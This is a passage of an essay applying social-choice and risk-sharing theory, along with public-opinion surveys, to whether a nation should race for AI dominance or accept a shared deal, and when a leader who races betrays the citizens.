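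Adding up utilities requires a common scale, so suppose everyone's utility is 0 for defeat and 1 for victory. The race is worth 0.6 to everyone, while the deal is worth 0.5 to a linear citizen and 0.92 to a logarithmic one. In the country of 100, choosing the race over the deal raises the majority's total utility by 5.5 and lowers the minority's by 14.6, so the deal has the higher total. The table shows how many citizens must be linear for each method to favour racing.

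| How the country decides | Share of linear citizens needed to race |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | More than 50% |
| Adding up utilities on the 0-to-1 scale | More than 76% |
| Adding up what each option is worth in units | More than 83% |
| Racing only if everyone agrees | 100% |

At a 55% chance of winning, only the majority vote favours racing. But the 0-to-1 utility scale is also a choice, and if each linear citizen's utility counted 2.7 times as much, the sum would favour racing too. The methods disagree only when the chance of winning is between about 50% and 92%. Everyone prefers the deal below that range and racing above it.

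The minority could also pay the majority to change its vote. If each cautious citizen gave up about 1,220 of their 5,000 units, every linear citizen could have 6,000 for certain, which is what they think the race is worth. The cautious citizens would keep about 3,780 each, which they much prefer to the race. As with payments to a leader, the difficulty is making sure people keep their promises.

### Can citizens share the risk?

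People can accept larger gambles if they divide the gains and losses. Suppose someone is only just willing to toss a coin to win $10,000 or lose $5,000. A hundred such people could toss a coin to win $1 million or lose $500,000, because each person's part of the bet would be the same as before. The $10,000 is roughly what economists call this person's risk tolerance. In 1968 the economist Robert Wilson proved a general rule, which Hara and colleagues restate. If people agree on the probabilities and share a risk efficiently, the group's tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances:

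T = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

A group can therefore behave like one person who is less risk-averse than any of its members. This seems to undermine the argument for caution, since a country has many millions of members.

Governments use a similar idea to justify risky projects. Gallagher and Snow's *Evaluating uncertain public projects* describes a theorem by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind, according to which the cost of a public project's risk becomes negligible when enough people share it. If a bridge loses $100 million, 100 million taxpayers lose $1 each, so the government can judge the project by its average result alone. But according to Rees's *A Note on the Arrow Lind Theorem*, the theorem holds only if each person's share shrinks towards zero as the population grows and the project's returns are unrelated to people's other income.

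A race for dominance meets neither condition. Citizens of a conquered country can't divide the loss of freedom among themselves, because each loses it in full however many others do. Defeat would also damage incomes across the whole economy. Even if only money were at stake, a larger population wouldn't help. In Forethought's example, the losing country's wealth falls from 10 units to 1, so its citizens lose nine tenths of their wealth on average whether there are a thousand of them or a billion.

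Wilson's formula leads to the same conclusion. With logarithmic utility, a person's risk tolerance equals their wealth, so the tolerances of a country's citizens add up to the country's wealth. If they share risks efficiently, the country behaves like one person with logarithmic utility who owns all its wealth. It can take a larger bet than any citizen could, but it is as averse to losing nine tenths of its wealth as a citizen is to losing nine tenths of theirs. Forethought's treatment of the United States and China as two people is therefore more reasonable than it looks, provided that their citizens have logarithmic utility and share risks well.

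In the country where 55% are linear, the bold citizens couldn't compensate the cautious ones for the risk of a race. Defeat would leave 100 units for 100 people. Even if the cautious citizens got all of it, each of them would also need about 860,000 units after a victory to be as happy as with the deal. Together they would need nearly 39 times what the country would win. The cautious citizens can, however, compensate the bold ones for accepting a deal.

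Countries could still share the risk with each other. One side wins the race and the other loses, so together they end up with 10,001 units whoever wins. Hara and colleagues explain that under efficient sharing, what each party gets depends only on the total. The total here is fixed, so each country should get the same amount whoever wins. The theory that seemed to justify bolder nations therefore supports a deal between them that guarantees each a share.

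Wilson's result also doesn't mean that every group behaves like a sensible individual. In *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989) prove that a group's choices are simple only if its members' curves all have the same basic shape, such as logarithmic. A mixed group may reject two gambles and yet accept a coin toss between them. In a couple planning a holiday, for example, she may veto the beach and he may veto the mountains, though both would rather toss a coin between the two than stay at home. A country with a mixture of curves may likewise have no settled view of a gamble until its citizens know who would get what.

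### When citizens disagree about the odds

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but people debating AI rarely do. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) looked for a way to combine group members' beliefs into one set of probabilities and their values into one utility function. The method had to respect any belief that all the members shared and never choose an option when everyone preferred another. They proved that a group can meet these conditions only by adopting one member's beliefs and ignoring everyone else's.

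In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) found a similar result in a different framework and showed that a stronger unanimity condition can rule out every method. The exceptions are groups whose members all have the same probabilities or all have the same utilities.

Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two gentlemen planning a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is about 85% or better. If both are that confident, both want the duel, although they can't both be right. A society that averaged their beliefs would give each man a 50% chance and an expected utility of −2, so it would stop a duel that both men want. To be sure of never overruling a choice they agree on, it would have to adopt one man's beliefs and values.

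Mongin calls this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", and a vote on AI could produce it. Suppose that supporters of both American parties value dominance under their own president at 1, a deal at 0 and dominance under the other party's president at −5. If each side is 90% sure that it will hold the White House when the race ends, everyone votes to race. But one side will be wrong, and its loss will be five times the other's gain. A president could truthfully say that the whole country had voted for the gamble, but that would be a poor reason to take it.

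Gilboa and colleagues conclude that society needs to follow a unanimous preference only when people also agree on the relevant probabilities. With this weaker condition, society can combine beliefs in a weighted sum, just as it combines utilities. They warn that a president elected by a slim majority may take the impossibility results to mean that nobody can represent everyone, and so feel free to ignore the other voters. They argue that the results don't justify this.

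Even then, there is more than one way to combine beliefs. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, argues for multiplying people's probabilities together in a certain way instead of averaging them, so that the group's beliefs stay consistent as it learns more. The choice of method can change whether a country should race. Suppose all citizens are linear, the country has a 60% chance of winning if AI doesn't kill everyone, and people count extinction as no worse than having nothing. The country should then race only if the risk of extinction is below about 17%. If half the citizens put the risk at 1% and the other half at 50%, the average is 25.5%, so the country should take the deal. Dietrich's method, with equal weights, gives about 9%, so the country should race.

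### What do citizens say they want?

Surveys can show whether people want caution, though they can't measure a nation's utility curve. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. The proposals aimed either to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation. They also differed in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. The survey combined these features at random so that the researchers could separate each one's effect.

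People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. Because the two proposals in a pair often had the same aim, these figures imply that people chose safety over innovation roughly three times in five when the aims differed. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable.

Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but in the main analysis the difference was too small to rule out chance. They supported regulating AI in general more strongly than people in any of the other countries, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale. A guaranteed share would need an international agreement, however, and of the two publics that matter most, the Chinese preferred national rules to international ones and the Americans had no clear preference.

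Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. An aim of safety had an effect 8.5 percentage points weaker among the elite. This fits the suspicion that people near the top are more willing to take risks with AI, but it is weak evidence about rulers, because the researchers hadn't planned the comparison and the elite respondents were professionals and managers, not national leaders. Private interest is only one possible explanation. Greater knowledge probably isn't the reason, since people who knew more about AI cared about safety about as much as everyone else. The elite were also keener to have governments write the rules instead of technology firms, which doesn't suggest that they were simply siding with the industry.

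Americans also favour caution in other polls. Roussel and colleagues report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the Future of Life Institute's 2025 finding that 64% oppose developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. They also cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and report that about 60% supported a six-month pause that year.

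Someone with linear utility could give the same answer as the 64%, so that figure may not be the share of Americans who are averse to risk. In the example with 60% odds, a linear citizen prefers the deal if they think the risk of extinction is above 17%. The poll results therefore don't distinguish people who dislike gambling from those who think this gamble is a bad one. Both groups would want their leader to hold back, but better evidence of safety might persuade only the second to race.

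### How much depends on the question?

The statement supported by 64% of Americans doesn't mention China, and Lundgren and Tallberg didn't ask people whether their country should hold back if a rival refused to. The same person could answer that question very differently.

Leaving extinction aside, the citizen with logarithmic utility and a 60% chance of winning values the race at 251 units. If a pollster asks whether both countries should stop and share the gains, she says yes, because that deal is worth 5,000. If asked whether her own country should stop while the rival carries on, she says no, because losing is worth 1. A campaigner for a moratorium could accurately quote her first answer, and a hawk could accurately quote her second. A good survey would include both questions, along with one about how likely she thinks the rival is to keep a deal.

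Small details also affect answers. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people chose the proposal listed first 55.8% of the time, so its position mattered about as much as whether it aimed at safety or innovation. This doesn't distort the results, because each kind of proposal came first equally often, but it suggests many people don't hold their opinions very firmly. The preference for government rules also grew by three or four percentage points after people answered questions about another use of AI. The preference for safety is one of the sturdier findings, because it didn't change significantly with the order of the topics and was slightly stronger among the 61% of respondents who passed a demanding attention test.

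Leaders can change public opinion by changing what people believe about the odds, without making anyone more willing to take risks. If a president persuades the citizen in the example that her country has a 95% chance of winning, the race becomes worth about 6,300 units to her, and she supports it. Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinions to shift as people experience AI, and note that views of nuclear energy have responded strongly to perceived risks and major events. In their data, neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted support for regulating AI. That may mean people don't yet treat it as a party issue, which would leave politicians plenty of room to make it one.

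Chinese opinion is harder to interpret. The government controls much of what people read about the United States and AI, so a survey may partly measure the government's message. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise official policy, even in an online survey. Of the seven publics, the Chinese showed the strongest preference for government over private authority, which may be sincere but is also the safest answer to give.

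### When would racing be a betrayal?

A leader can betray citizens even if the nation has no single attitude to risk. Company law offers a comparison. Smith explains that American courts expect managers to act for their shareholders. This "duty of loyalty" requires managers to set aside their own financial stakes, even though shareholders differ in how much risk they want. For a political leader, the equivalent test is whether he would still race if he had no private payoff.

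Suppose a leader with logarithmic utility values dominance as much as an extra 150-fold rise in wealth, which is just enough to make him race at 60% odds. He fails the test of loyalty whatever his citizens want, but the harm he does depends on their preferences. If 55% of them have linear utility, the majority wanted to race too, and the cautious minority can blame their fellow citizens as much as the leader. If only 30% have linear utility, he acts against the majority, the sum of utilities and the sum in units, and if none do, he acts against every citizen's wishes.

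Barsky's survey suggests that few people have linear utility, at least over income, and the polls suggest that most people want more caution with AI. So when the odds are fairly close and a reliable deal is available, a leader who races for private reasons is probably betraying most citizens, however we count them. The accusation is weaker when one side is far ahead or many citizens want dominance for its own sake, because the leader may then be choosing whichever defensible account of what the public wants suits him best.

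The accusation of betrayal is weakest when no deal is available, because even cautious citizens may then prefer to race rather than accept certain defeat. If a leader betrayed them, he did it earlier, by turning down a deal or never seriously looking for one.
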